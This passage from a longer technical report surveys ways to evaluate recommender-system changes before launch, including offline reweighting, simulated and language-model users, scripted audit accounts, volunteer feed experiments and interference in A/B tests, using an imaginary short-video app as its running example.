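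Netflix has stronger evidence for reweighting. Its homepage consists of rows of titles, and the staff who compile them want to know how much viewing each row adds. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) estimated this from logs of a system that deliberately explores and records its probabilities, then compared the estimates with 11 A/B tests in which Netflix had removed rows. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the test results. However, there were only 11 tests, and the researchers chose their estimator after trying several, so the fit might be worse on new tests. The task was also easier because Netflix was already showing the rows, whereas a new kind of row would present the same problem as item C.

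The Korean company NAVER uses offline estimates to decide which advertising models get an A/B test at all. In a comparison with a live test, its method correctly predicted the direction of change 92.9% of the time, although its correlation with the live results was only 0.653 (*Breaking Determinism* (2025)). One candidate scored so low that the company never tested it on users. Skipping the test saves money and spares users a bad model. But nobody finds out when such a rejection is a mistake, and the three-item example shows how a better system can get a lower estimate.

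### Offline tests that contradict each other

Without live results, researchers can at least check whether different offline tests agree. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) ranked about a hundred versions of standard recommenders in two ways, with the ordinary test on hidden interactions and with a test on unusually complete records of what people like. The film records came from 51 MovieLens users who had judged a large pool of titles. The short-video records came from KuaiRec, a dataset for which the app Kuaishou had shown 1,411 users nearly all of 3,327 videos.

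The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. On MovieLens the highest value was 0.43, so the two tests ordered about seven in ten pairs of recommenders the same way. On KuaiRec every value was negative, from −0.17 to −0.59. The recommender that did best on the complete KuaiRec records never ranked higher than 27th in the ordinary test.

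The KuaiRec result may exaggerate the problem. Its data are not in time order, so the researchers had to hide interactions at random. They also treated the proportion of a video that people watched as a rating, which may have put some models at a disadvantage. The reversal therefore can't be assumed to be typical, but even the MovieLens result gives only weak support for choosing between two similar recommenders on an ordinary offline score.

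One engineer whom Yan and colleagues interviewed said it was "not rare" to detect another bias after deployment. A second engineer described repeatedly debiasing a model as user data came in, and worried that this might confirm what the team already believed.

Not all of those late discoveries reflect a limit of offline testing. At most of these companies, the specialist fairness team joined only once a model was in online testing, and every interviewee spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. Yan and colleagues suggest that earlier help might have caught some problems while they were easier to fix. We can't tell from the interviews how many biases were already visible in the logs and how many appeared only when people used the new system.

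### When an offline test beats an A/B test

In *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) found a case where an offline test is more reliable than an A/B test, although companies usually use offline tests to screen recommenders and A/B tests to make the final decision. They simulated 10,000 A/B tests between two fairly similar recommenders, one of them truly better. Comparing the two groups' averages picked the wrong recommender in 27.49% of the trials, while reweighting the data from just one recommender picked the wrong one in 9.05%.

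This happens because an A/B test compares different people, so any chance difference between the groups distorts the comparison. The offline method estimates both recommenders from the same people, so an unusually enthusiastic sample raises both estimates and much of the luck cancels out. In symbols, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the last term is zero when the groups are independent. Suppose each A/B average has a typical error of 1 point. The difference between them then has a typical error of √(1 + 1) = 1.4 points. Offline estimates might each be off by 2 points, but with a correlation of 0.95 their difference has a typical error of only √(4 + 4 − 7.6) = 0.6.

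The advantage depends on conditions that the simulation guaranteed. Both recommenders gave every video some chance of appearing, and the researchers knew the exact probabilities. They took the simulated viewers' responses from the complete KuaiRec records and added random noise, so a viewer's underlying response to a video was the same whichever recommender chose it. When the two recommenders differ a lot, some weights become very large and the offline comparison becomes unstable.

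The result also concerns random error, which an A/B test can reduce by including more people. Konishi and colleagues used samples of 50 to 500 observations in one of their experiments, whereas a large platform can enrol millions of users. Their method keeps the A/B test but reweights the data from both groups. It brought the error rate down to 5% with 100 to 200 observations, while plain averages needed 350 to 400.

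An offline test can be more precise than a small A/B test when the change is small and the system already varies what it shows.

### What a complete log would still leave out

If the short-video app had shown its users every video in random order and recorded every probability and response, coverage would hold for each video, and the estimator would not miss any video as it missed item C. Staff still could not be sure how people would react to the heavier comment weight.

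The mathematics assumes that users come from a fixed population and that a person's response depends only on who they are and what they see at that moment. Sachdeva and colleagues state this assumption at the outset. But someone who enjoys seeing one quarrel in their feed may be sick of quarrels after two weeks of them, or may have started arguing with strangers every evening. A log from a varied feed with only isolated quarrels doesn't contain either reaction.

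If the old system opened 10% of sessions with a quarrel, chosen independently, the probability that a user got a quarrel first every day for a fortnight is 0.1¹⁴, or one in a hundred trillion. Staff who searched the log for such a user would almost certainly find none among 20 million. The log can therefore cover every choice that the new system would make and still contain no user who got those choices day after day.

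Parajuli and colleagues argue more generally that even perfect and complete data may miss the effects of the interface, feedback loops and long-term satisfaction. The log also has no responses to argumentative videos that creators might start making after the change, and reweighting old clicks cannot supply those responses.

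## Testing on simulated users, test accounts and volunteers

Before an A/B test, staff can get some idea of how people will react to a new feed by simulating users, running scripted accounts on the real software, or changing the feeds of people who have agreed to take part. All three methods rely partly on assumptions about how people behave to fill in data missing from the log.

### Simulating the feedback loop

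A simulation lets staff run months or years of the feedback loop before launch. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, followed a typical procedure, using film ratings from MovieLens:

1. Give each simulated user a real person's history up to a start date.
2. Train the recommender on all the histories.
3. Produce ten recommendations for each user.
4. Apply a rule, called a choice model, that decides which of the ten the user watches.
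5. Add those films to the user's history and go back to step 2.

They repeated this 24 times, with each round representing 30 days. The assumptions about people are all in step 4, and they are often crude. Under one common rule, simulated users choose the top two recommendations. Under another, they choose two at random. Other rules make a film less likely to be chosen the further down the list it is.

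The researchers used the histories of 2,461 people who kept rating films during those two years, so they could compare the simulated choices with real ones. They tried 14 choice models with five recommenders. Even in the best combination, a simulated choice matched a film the person rated in the same month in only 4.2% of months. This is a hard test, since people rated about two films a month from a catalogue of nearly 14,000.

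The simulated users looked much more realistic when the researchers compared the mix of genres in their histories with that in real users' histories. The best choice model scored 0.873, where 1 means an identical mix. But it also scored 0.864 with random recommendations, partly because the simulated and real histories began with the same real films. A high score on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a simulation is realistic.

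The two measures also favoured different rules. One rule gave the best match on individual films with three of the five recommenders, but with all five it gave the worst match on genres more often than any other rule. An assessor therefore has to know which aspect of behaviour a simulator reproduces well.

No rule was the best fit on genres for more than 26% of users. When Ungruh and colleagues gave each user the rule that had fitted them best, the match on genres improved only slightly (from 0.873 to 0.878 with one recommender). They chose each user's rule using the same two years of data they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller in a new period.

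### How a wrong assumption grows

A small mistake about behaviour can become a large one because the recommender retrains on the simulated choices. Suppose quarrels make up 10% of the feed on the imaginary short-video app, and people comment on a quarrel r times as often as on other videos. Suppose also that each monthly retraining multiplies the odds of showing a quarrel by r:

new odds = old odds × r

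If r is really 1.1 but the simulator's designers assume 1.2, the forecasts diverge like this:

| Retrainings | Quarrels in the feed if r = 1.1 | Quarrels in the feed if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 11.8% |
| 6 | 16.4% | 24.9% |
| 12 | 25.9% | 49.8% |

After one month the error is less than a percentage point, and staff who checked the simulator against a month of real data might not notice it. After a year the simulator predicts almost twice as many quarrels as there would be. Adding more simulated users doesn't help, because they all have the same error. If people gradually tire of quarrels, r falls over time and both forecasts are too high.

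The size of this problem depends on the system. Barlacchi and colleagues ran simulations with different assumed adoption rates, meaning how often users follow a recommendation. They measured how unevenly purchases were spread with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product sells equally and close to 1 when a few products take nearly all the sales. With one recommender and the Amazon data, it was 0.71 if users ignored the recommendations and 0.95 if they always followed them. With the Last.fm data, the adoption rate made much less difference to how concentrated listening was. A wrong guess about the rate would have mattered much more for the shop than for the music service, which the researchers could only learn by trying a range of values.

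Simulated users can be useful even when they are unrealistic. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021), which sets out an early general framework for such simulations, suggests that they don't need very realistic user models. For example, a simulated user might watch every video of a quarrel to the end and skip everything else, which probably no real person does. If that user is shown nothing but quarrels after 50 videos, staff have learned that the recommender can narrow a feed to a single kind of video.

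### Language models as users

Recent simulators replace the fixed rule with a language model. The model receives a description of a person, some of their history and a page of recommendations, and it outputs an action such as clicking, skipping or leaving. Because it can process an item's text and sometimes its images, it can produce a reaction to a kind of video that is missing from the logs, though real people may not react the same way.

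In *PsyBer-Agent*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated users change over time. After every item, their program updates three numbers for each user, which stand for mental energy, emotional satisfaction and how well the content fits the user's self-image. Mental energy rises when an item is attractive and falls when items are demanding or repetitive, so a simulated user can get tired of quarrels. The researchers chose the update rules themselves and say the numbers are not validated psychological measurements.

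In one test, 500 people and 500 simulated users saw recommendations from the same system in the same interface. The people's click rate was 30.0% and the simulated users' was 29.6%. In a harder test on film data, the program that simulated the users had to reproduce ten logged decisions from each of 500 real users. It got 27.5% of the decisions right, while four other simulators got between 12.8% and 25.4% right.

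These results don't conflict, because a click rate measures only how often users click. A program that clicked at random 30% of the time would match the people's click rate exactly without using any information about what they like. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the close match doesn't show that their simulator can predict satisfaction, or which of several recommenders would win a live A/B test. The correlation between how often simulated and real users chose each item also varied by subject, and was above 0.5 for magazine subscriptions but below 0.2 for films.

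Training simulators on human behaviour seems to make them more accurate. *AlignUSER* (2026) reports that a simulator trained to match people predicted their exact next action with 51% accuracy, against 22% for GPT-4.1 given only instructions. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the gap may be smaller with newer ones. A simulator that is wrong about half the time could still predict averages well enough if its errors aren't all in the same direction.

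There is some evidence that simulated users behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people using AI agents to complete tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too similar to one another, rarely showed realistic frustration, and gave more positive feedback than the real people did. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations whose outcomes were known. After a sales pitch, simulated customers went on deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones.

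Neither comparison involved a feed, which people can leave just by closing an app, but the same bias would matter a great deal there. If simulated users put up with a feed full of quarrels that would drive real people away, a test of the heavier comment weight would miss one of its main drawbacks.

Designers of recommender simulators often give each simulated user an activity level, which should affect only how long the user browses. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* that it also changed what the simulated users liked. A company that simulated its heaviest users could end up testing its recommender on users with the wrong tastes. The researchers reduced the problem by having the simulator check each page against the user's usual standard before the user browsed further.

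### Scripted accounts on the real system

A test account, which auditors often call a sock puppet, is operated by a program that follows a script. For example, the program might watch every video with certain hashtags to the end and skip the rest. Because the real recommender responds, staff don't have to model it, and they may find bugs that a simulation would leave out. Outsiders can also use test accounts without the company's help.

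A script, rather than a person, still controls the test account. Suppose an account on the imaginary app comments on every video of a quarrel, and after 500 videos its feed is 60% quarrels. Staff now know that the new version can do this to somebody, but not how many people comment like that or whether a person would have closed the app after the tenth quarrel.

Even the system's own behavior is hard to measure with test accounts. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated several earlier audits by other researchers in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. They ran pairs of accounts that differed in one respect, such as location or whether the account liked certain videos, with four sessions of 250 videos each. When two accounts did exactly the same things, the hashtags in their feeds were only 10% similar on average. An auditor who compared just two accounts could easily mistake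 this noise for an effect of the factor being tested.

The result also depended on the measure. Setting an account's location to another country changed its feed drastically by a strict count of shared hashtags. By a looser count, feeds in different countries were still about 65% similar, compared with 80–90% for accounts in the same country.

The earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos for longer did. TikTok's algorithm might have changed, or just the videos on the platform. The researchers couldn't tell which, because the earlier teams had not published the videos their accounts were shown.

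Another possibility is that the recommender never received the signals that the scripts were meant to test. When the researchers requested their accounts' data from TikTok, the viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website. TikTok also banned five of the researchers' accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. These problems mostly affect outsiders, because a company that tests its own system can exempt its accounts from bans and check that the system receives every like.

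Scripted accounts also tend to behave more simply than people. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of how TikTok profiles minors and advertises to them, gave each account a single interest and acknowledges that real adolescents have several overlapping ones. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) describes scripted accounts that watch only misinformation, but collected its recommendations from real people's YouTube accounts instead.

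### Replaying a real person's history

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined bots with real users' viewing histories to test whether YouTube's recommendations led people to more partisan videos than they would have chosen anyway. Studies of real viewing couldn't settle this because they recorded what people watched but not what YouTube had offered them. Studies with test accounts recorded the recommendations but had no real person's viewing to compare them with.

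For each of 125 watch histories from a panel of American internet users, four accounts first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three each followed a fixed rule, choosing either the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real users had watched. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist channels and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender had, if anything, a moderating influence, and that viewing mostly reflected people's own preferences.

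This is good evidence that passively accepting YouTube's recommendations did not lead to extreme videos, at least in early 2023. It is weaker evidence about people who use recommendations selectively. A viewer with 30 videos in the sidebar may pick the most partisan one every time, which none of the scripts did. Earlier recommendations had probably also shaped the real histories, so the difference between the accounts doesn't reflect preference alone. The histories covered only desktop viewing, and the accounts played several months of it in two or three days.

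The researchers also switched accounts from a far-right history to a centrist one. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. Test accounts suit this question because it concerns how the system responds to a given behaviour, not how many people behave that way.

A company could adapt this method before a launch by replaying the same viewing histories through the old and new rankings. This would show how the recommendations differ for real viewing patterns, including rare ones. The company would still need to test with people to learn how they respond to those recommendations.

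### Volunteers with altered feeds

In a laboratory, researchers can build a copy of a platform and show everyone the same posts. This gives them a lot of control, but participants see posts from strangers in an unfamiliar app. They also know they are being studied, which may change how they behave (the Hawthorne effect).

Researchers can use a browser extension to change a person's real feed. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how. The extension intercepts the posts that the platform sends to the browser, scores them or has a server score them, and reorders them before they appear. It can also remove posts, and insert new ones if the researchers have a source for them. But it can normally reorder only the posts that the platform has already selected, so researchers can't easily test a different selection from the whole catalogue.

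The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested three of the entries and two algorithms of their own on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. A random group kept the platforms' own rankings, and the others each got one of the five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and moved down insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources. All feeds, including the control group's, went through the same server with the same half-second delay, so slower loading couldn't explain any difference.

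Averaged over the five alternatives, the main effects were:

| Outcome | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Index of affective polarization (favouring one's own party's supporters over the other's) | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth towards the two parties, on a 100-point scale | −1.5 points |
| Index of good experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
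| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The researchers found no significant change in wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers suggest that the experience may have worsened because they had no real chance to test their rankings on users first, or because news about the other side is unpleasant to read.

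These effects are small. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a shift of 0.027 standard deviations means that a random person with a new ranking would be less polarized than a random person in the control group about 50.8% of the time, instead of 50%. But 1.5 points is about as much as the gap in warmth has grown in two and a half years in the United States. All five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because the researchers compared all five with the same control group, and a quirk in that group would affect every comparison. An earlier ten-day experiment on X found a similar drop of 2.1 points, which gives some support to the result.

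### Who volunteers, and what they can't show

Few people will let researchers read and rearrange their feeds for months. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 17,095 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. The people who left were similar to those who stayed in the characteristics the researchers measured, and the dropout rate didn't differ between rankings, so dropout probably didn't create the effect. But all the participants came from market research panels and reported doing at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The extension didn't work in mobile apps, so most participants probably still saw the ordinary rankings for part of the day.

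Volunteers can be especially unlike the people most at risk. Piccardi and colleagues cite a finding that 1% of users saw 80% of the fake news on Twitter during the 2016 election. A random sample of 1,000 users would contain about ten of these heavily exposed users, and a sample of volunteers might contain none.

The effect of being observed is harder to estimate. Participants in the challenge knew they were in an experiment, but not which ranking they had. If being observed makes everyone write 10% fewer comments, a comparison between the groups is still roughly right. The comparison fails if being observed changes how people respond to the new ranking. Someone who knows researchers can read her comments may stay out of a quarrel she would normally join, and a trial would then underestimate how much abuse the heavier comment weight causes.

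Volunteers are also too few to change what creators make. On an app with 20 million users, 10,000 volunteers are 0.05% of the audience. If a creator's video gets 10,000 views, about five would come from volunteers, and the creator wouldn't notice losing them. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because users would share less divisive posts and creators would adapt. Their experiment could not test this prediction, though it may be right.

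### How much weight a result deserves

An assessor can begin by changing the simulation's assumptions. Suppose it shows more abuse under the heavier comment weight whether users follow 20% or 80% of the recommendations, and whether or not they get bored. Then the direction of the result doesn't depend on either assumption. If the result reverses when users get bored, staff need to find out how quickly real people get bored.

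Repeating the simulation with several language models is less informative than it would be if their errors were independent, because the models may agree when they share a mistake. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) used six models to predict how people in 12 countries had answered 60 survey questions, and found that 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six.

Some shared mistakes cancel out in a comparison. In Zerhoudi's data, 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so it disappeared when countries were compared. Even so, the average error only fell from 19.9 to 16.6 percentage points. A simulator can correctly measure the difference between the old and new versions of a recommender only if its bias is the same for both. Overstating satisfaction by 10 points for both versions doesn't change the difference between them. But if simulated users never tire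 of quarrels, the simulator will overstate satisfaction more for the version with more quarrels, and the comparison will be wrong.

A stricter check is to compare simulated results with those of past experiments. *AlignUSER* and *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) both describe simulating 55 A/B tests that a food recommendation platform had already run, and correlating the simulated number of pages visited with the real one. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, the simulated users had only information from before each test, which prevents the data leakage that spoils many offline evaluations. A company could do the same with its own past tests. If the simulation predicted page visits well, that would be a reason to trust its next prediction of page visits, but not a prediction about distress. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* also uses GPT-4o to judge whether simulated behaviour looks human, which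 is less useful because behaviour can look human without being what these particular users would do.

For a new kind of change, there may be no past experiment to compare with. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) sets out the conditions under which simulated responses reveal the effect on people. One condition is that once we know someone's characteristics and simulated response, knowing which version they saw doesn't help predict their real response. This would fail if one version bored people more than the other and the simulator didn't reproduce that difference. A pilot study with real people can show that the condition is false, but can't prove that it holds. The paper calls A/B tests on language models "correct only by assumption", and says the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would be most useful.

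A company that tests on volunteers has an advantage over outside researchers because it also has the logs of everyone who didn't volunteer. It can check whether volunteers who kept the old ranking behave like other users. If these volunteers write half as many comments as other users, they are a poor guide to what the heavier comment weight will do. Similar comment rates are encouraging, although volunteers could still differ in ways the logs don't record.

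An assessor should also require less evidence to raise a warning than to declare the system safe. If one realistic test account gets a feed full of self-harm videos, that is reason enough to hold the launch and investigate, because some real users may behave like that account. Harmless feeds on a hundred accounts show only how the system responds to those hundred scripts, which may not cover how other users behave.

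## Running an A/B test on part of the audience

An A/B test avoids most of the problems with simulations and recruited participants because its users haven't volunteered and use the ordinary app as they normally would. Companies rely heavily on such tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year.

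### What random assignment establishes

On the imaginary short-video app, a test of the heavier comment weight might go like this:

1. Staff choose the measures, the thresholds and the length of the test in advance.
2. A program converts each user's ID into a random-looking number and uses it to pick 200,000 users for the new version and 200,000 for a control group on the old one.
3. Everyone keeps the same version for two weeks.
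4. Staff compare the two groups' averages.

An A/B test assigns users to a version at random, so the groups have about the same mix of ages, languages and willingness to argue, as well as of characteristics that nobody recorded. Outside events during the test, such as an election, affect both groups. If the groups' results differ by more than chance can explain, the new version caused the difference.

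Suppose the control group writes 0.50 comments per person per day and the new group 0.53. Most people write none and a few write dozens, so the standard deviation might be 3. The standard error of the difference is then

3 × √(2 ÷ 200,000) = 0.0095

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.011 to 0.049. The heavier weight has raised commenting by somewhere between 2% and 10%.

This reasoning assumes that a person's outcome depends only on which version that person has. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. It is reasonable for a trial of blood pressure pills, since one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient. But users of one app watch the same videos, read each other's comments and supply training data to the same models, so one group's treatment can affect the other group's outcomes. This effect is called interference.

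### The difference a company wants to know

A launch gives everyone the new version, so the company wants to compare the app with everyone on the new version to the app with everyone on the old one. An A/B test instead compares two groups of users who share one app, and most of the app's users usually still have the old version.

Imagine that the new version shows more videos by unknown creators. Many of these videos are dull, which costs its users 1 point on a satisfaction score. But their reactions reveal which of the videos are good, and both versions train on that data. Recommendations therefore improve for everybody, in proportion to the share p of users who have the new version:

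old group's score = 100 + 6p

new group's score = 99 + 6p

| Share on the new version | Old group | New group | Measured difference | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | – | – | 100 |
| 10% | 100.6 | 99.6 | −1 | 100.5 |
| 50% | 103 | 102 | −1 | 102.5 |
| 90% | 105.4 | 104.4 | −1 | 104.5 |
| 100% | – | 105 | – | 105 |

Every test shows a loss of 1 point, but a full launch raises the score from 100 to 105. Testing more people would only narrow the confidence interval around −1.

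Keeping the new group small limits the contamination of the control group, but it doesn't show how the new version would perform after a full launch. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment with sleep reminders, had only 10% of users in its treatment group, so their behaviour made up a small share of the training data. In the example, if 1% of users have the new version, the old group scores 100.06, almost exactly what it would score with no test running. But the new group scores 99.06, even though the new version would score 105 if every user had it.

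The same arithmetic can hide a harm. Suppose the figures are now hostile comments per 10,000 comments that users read, and the new version is the one with the heavier comment weight. People who have it quarrel more, but they leave their hostile comments under videos that both groups watch, which adds 6p to both figures. Suppose also that the new group's figure is slightly lower because its feed favours long threads, where a larger share of the comments are friendly. The A/B test then shows the rate of hostile comments falling by 1%, but after launch it rises by 5%, the most that the company's plan allowed.

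People also react differently when everyone's situation changes than when only their own does. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* describes an experiment on how much people value other social apps if they have to give up TikTok. The value they placed on the other apps rose more when they gave up TikTok together than when they gave it up alone.

### Evidence of interference through training data

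Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, pointed out that the two versions in a test usually learn from pooled data, so companies cannot assume that they don't affect each other. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, named the resulting error "symbiosis bias". In the simplest form of their model, data from either version helps both versions equally, and

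bias = value of the old version's data − value of the new version's data

In the example with unknown creators, this is 0 − 6 = −6, which turns a true gain of 5 into a measured loss of 1.

They also simulated 100 users choosing among up to 1,000 items, with pairs of recommenders that ranged from random choice to perfect knowledge of each user's tastes. In the worst cases, an ordinary test exaggerated how often users took up a recommender's suggestions by nearly a factor of ten. The bias was often lopsided because one recommender's data helped its competitor much more than the competitor's data helped it.

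Brennan and colleagues' evidence from a real recommender comes from a test that assigned whole countries at random. In the treated countries, the system boosted recently published content. Control countries kept the old version, but viewers in those whose viewing overlapped most with treated countries also began to watch more of this content. We would expect this if data about new videos had leaked through the shared training pool. The researchers acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous proof, since countries with similar viewing may also have had similar trends.

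*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) covers a broader problem, defining "algorithm adaptation bias" as the effect measured in a test minus the effect of a full launch, whatever the cause. Besides training data, the causes it mentions are videos that can't go viral within a small test group, multiplayer games that need enough players on the same version, and creators who have no reason to adapt yet. Zheng and Zhao, who both work at the game platform Roblox, describe a new thumbnail format that showed no significant effect in tests before each of two launches but had positive effects after both. Changes to ranking formulas showed small gains in testing and larger ones after launch.

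They suspect that the bias usually favours the version that most users already have. Their cases fit this, but they chose those cases as illustrations and give no figures.

The bias can also favour the new version. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a test in which the new version uses information the old one lacks. Suppose the new version uses the day of the week and recommends long videos only at weekends, when people finish them. The old version learns from the pooled log that people finish long videos, and starts recommending them on weekdays too. The test has made the old version worse, so the new one looks better by comparison.

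### When the test still picks the better version

A biased estimate may still lead to the right decision. If a new recommender is 20% better and the test shows 10%, the company launches it anyway. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows when shared data changes which algorithm wins.

A recommender can be modeled as a program that repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. It can exploit, by choosing whatever has done best so far, or explore, by trying something less certain. Its regret is the total reward it has lost compared with always choosing the best option.

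Suppose 80% of viewers enjoy one video and 20% enjoy another. A greedy recommender shows each video once, then always shows the one with the higher average so far. There is a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance that the first viewer of the better video dislikes it and the first viewer of the worse one likes it. The better video then has an average of 0. The worse video's average will fall but can never reach 0, so the recommender shows the worse video forever. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of users.

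The greedy recommender can win an A/B test against one that explores if both learn from all the data, even though it would do worse if everyone had it. The exploring recommender sometimes shows the good video, the video's average rises, and the greedy recommender switches to it. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy recommender's expected regret then stops growing, while the exploring one's keeps growing because it keeps experimenting.

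In general, the paper finds that the test ranks the two recommenders in the wrong order when the worse one is worse because it explores too little. When it is worse because it explores too much, the test ranks them correctly, since other people's data doesn't stop it from wasting its own users' time. The proofs cover a few standard algorithms, which are much simpler than a video feed. The example with unknown creators fits the pattern, though, because the old version wins by using data from the new version's users, who were the ones shown the unknown creators.

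Companies often don't know which case they are in. Li and colleagues suggest watching the average over all users as the new version's share grows. If the average gets worse when more users get the apparent winner, the comparison may be wrong. In the table, the old version appears to win, but the overall average rises from 100.5 to 102.5 as the new version's share goes from 10% to 50%. Moving users back to the old version would lower the average, so this check flags the comparison. It would also flag the comparison of hostile comments, which become more common overall as more people get the version that seems to reduce them.

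However, the alarm depends on comparing different weeks, and random assignment doesn't prevent elections or school holidays from skewing that comparison. The change is also small at the shares where companies usually begin, since going from 1% to 5% moves the average by only 0.2 points.

### Ways to separate the groups

A company can assign whole clusters of users, such as countries or groups with similar viewing habits, to one version or the other, so that people mostly share data and comments with others on the same version. Some interference remains if the clusters overlap. For example, if Brazil got the new version and Portugal kept the old one, Portuguese viewers could still read Brazilian comments.

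Clusters also make the result much less precise, because people within one resemble each other. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of users, m the number in each cluster, and r the share of the variation that lies between clusters. With 200,000 users in 20 countries and r = 0.01, the test is about as precise as one with 2,000 independent users. In the simulations by Brennan and colleagues, clustering reduced the bias less than the other designs they tried, but it didn't add a new bias in the opposite direction.

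Another remedy is to train each version only on its own group's data. In the example with unknown creators, the old group then scores 100 and the new one 99 + 6p, where p is the share of users on the new version, so the measured difference is −1 + 6p. With half the users in each group, the test shows a gain of 2, which at least has the right sign. With only 5% on the new version, it still shows a loss of 0.7, because so few users supply the useful data.

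That calculation leaves out the general harm of training on less data. A model trained on data from 5% of users will usually do worse than an otherwise identical one trained on data from 95%. A company can make the comparison fairer by using groups of equal size and leaving out the remaining users, but both models then train on less data than they would after launch. The company also has to train and store separate models for each test, which becomes impractical with thousands of tests.

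Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, compared pooled and separate training in a live test at the Korean advertising company Dable. As a reference, they used a model that had served all the traffic in the test for two days and so learned only from its own data. They then collected mixed data from this model and another, and trained new versions on it in different ways. Advertisers paid 19.58 per click (in local currency) with the reference model, but only 9.73 with the version trained on pooled data and 10.74 with the one trained on separate data. They paid 20.02 with a version that left out the other model's records where the two models' bids would have differed too much.

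This is weak evidence for any particular remedy, because the final comparison involved one advertiser and lasted three days, and the reference's confidence interval ran from 13.33 to 32.16. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) proposes keeping all the records and weighting each by how likely it is to have come from one version or the other. In simulations, this had less bias and variance than other methods. Brennan and colleagues warn that those probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

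Neither separate nor weighted training stops users in different groups from watching the same videos. To prevent this, a company has to split the videos too. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google did this on a short-video platform with billions of users. For example, Google might assign 5% of users and 5% of videos to each version, and show those users only those videos. It often kept all of a creator's videos in the same group.

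The new version reserved some places in the feed for fresh and little-known videos. Ordinary tests of such changes often show no effect or a loss. Splitting the videos let Su and colleagues count how many succeeded after losing their reserved places. In the new group, 58.5% more videos got over 1,000 positive interactions within a week than in the control group, and the gap kept widening because creators in the new group made more videos that found an audience. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports that in a similar month-long test, creators uploaded more under the new version, and that this difference also grew.

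On the imaginary app, this design could reveal the hidden rise in hostile comments. Everyone commenting on the new group's videos would have the heavier comment weight, so that group's figure could reach the full 105 while the control group's stayed at 100.

The price is a smaller choice of videos. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured it at Snap by running the same recommender in every group and changing only how many creators each group could see. They compared engagement with new and little-known content to that of a group with access to 70% of creators:

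| Measure | 10% of creators | 2% of creators (and fewer viewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Story views | −1.2% | −7.6% |
| View time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Views of ten seconds or more | −16.7% | −38.5% |
| Stories watched to the end | −19.0% | −41.8% |

There was no new version, so these losses came from the design itself. The researchers' explanation is that the best of a few candidates is usually worse than the best of many. They model the loss as

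loss = 1 − s^(1/a)

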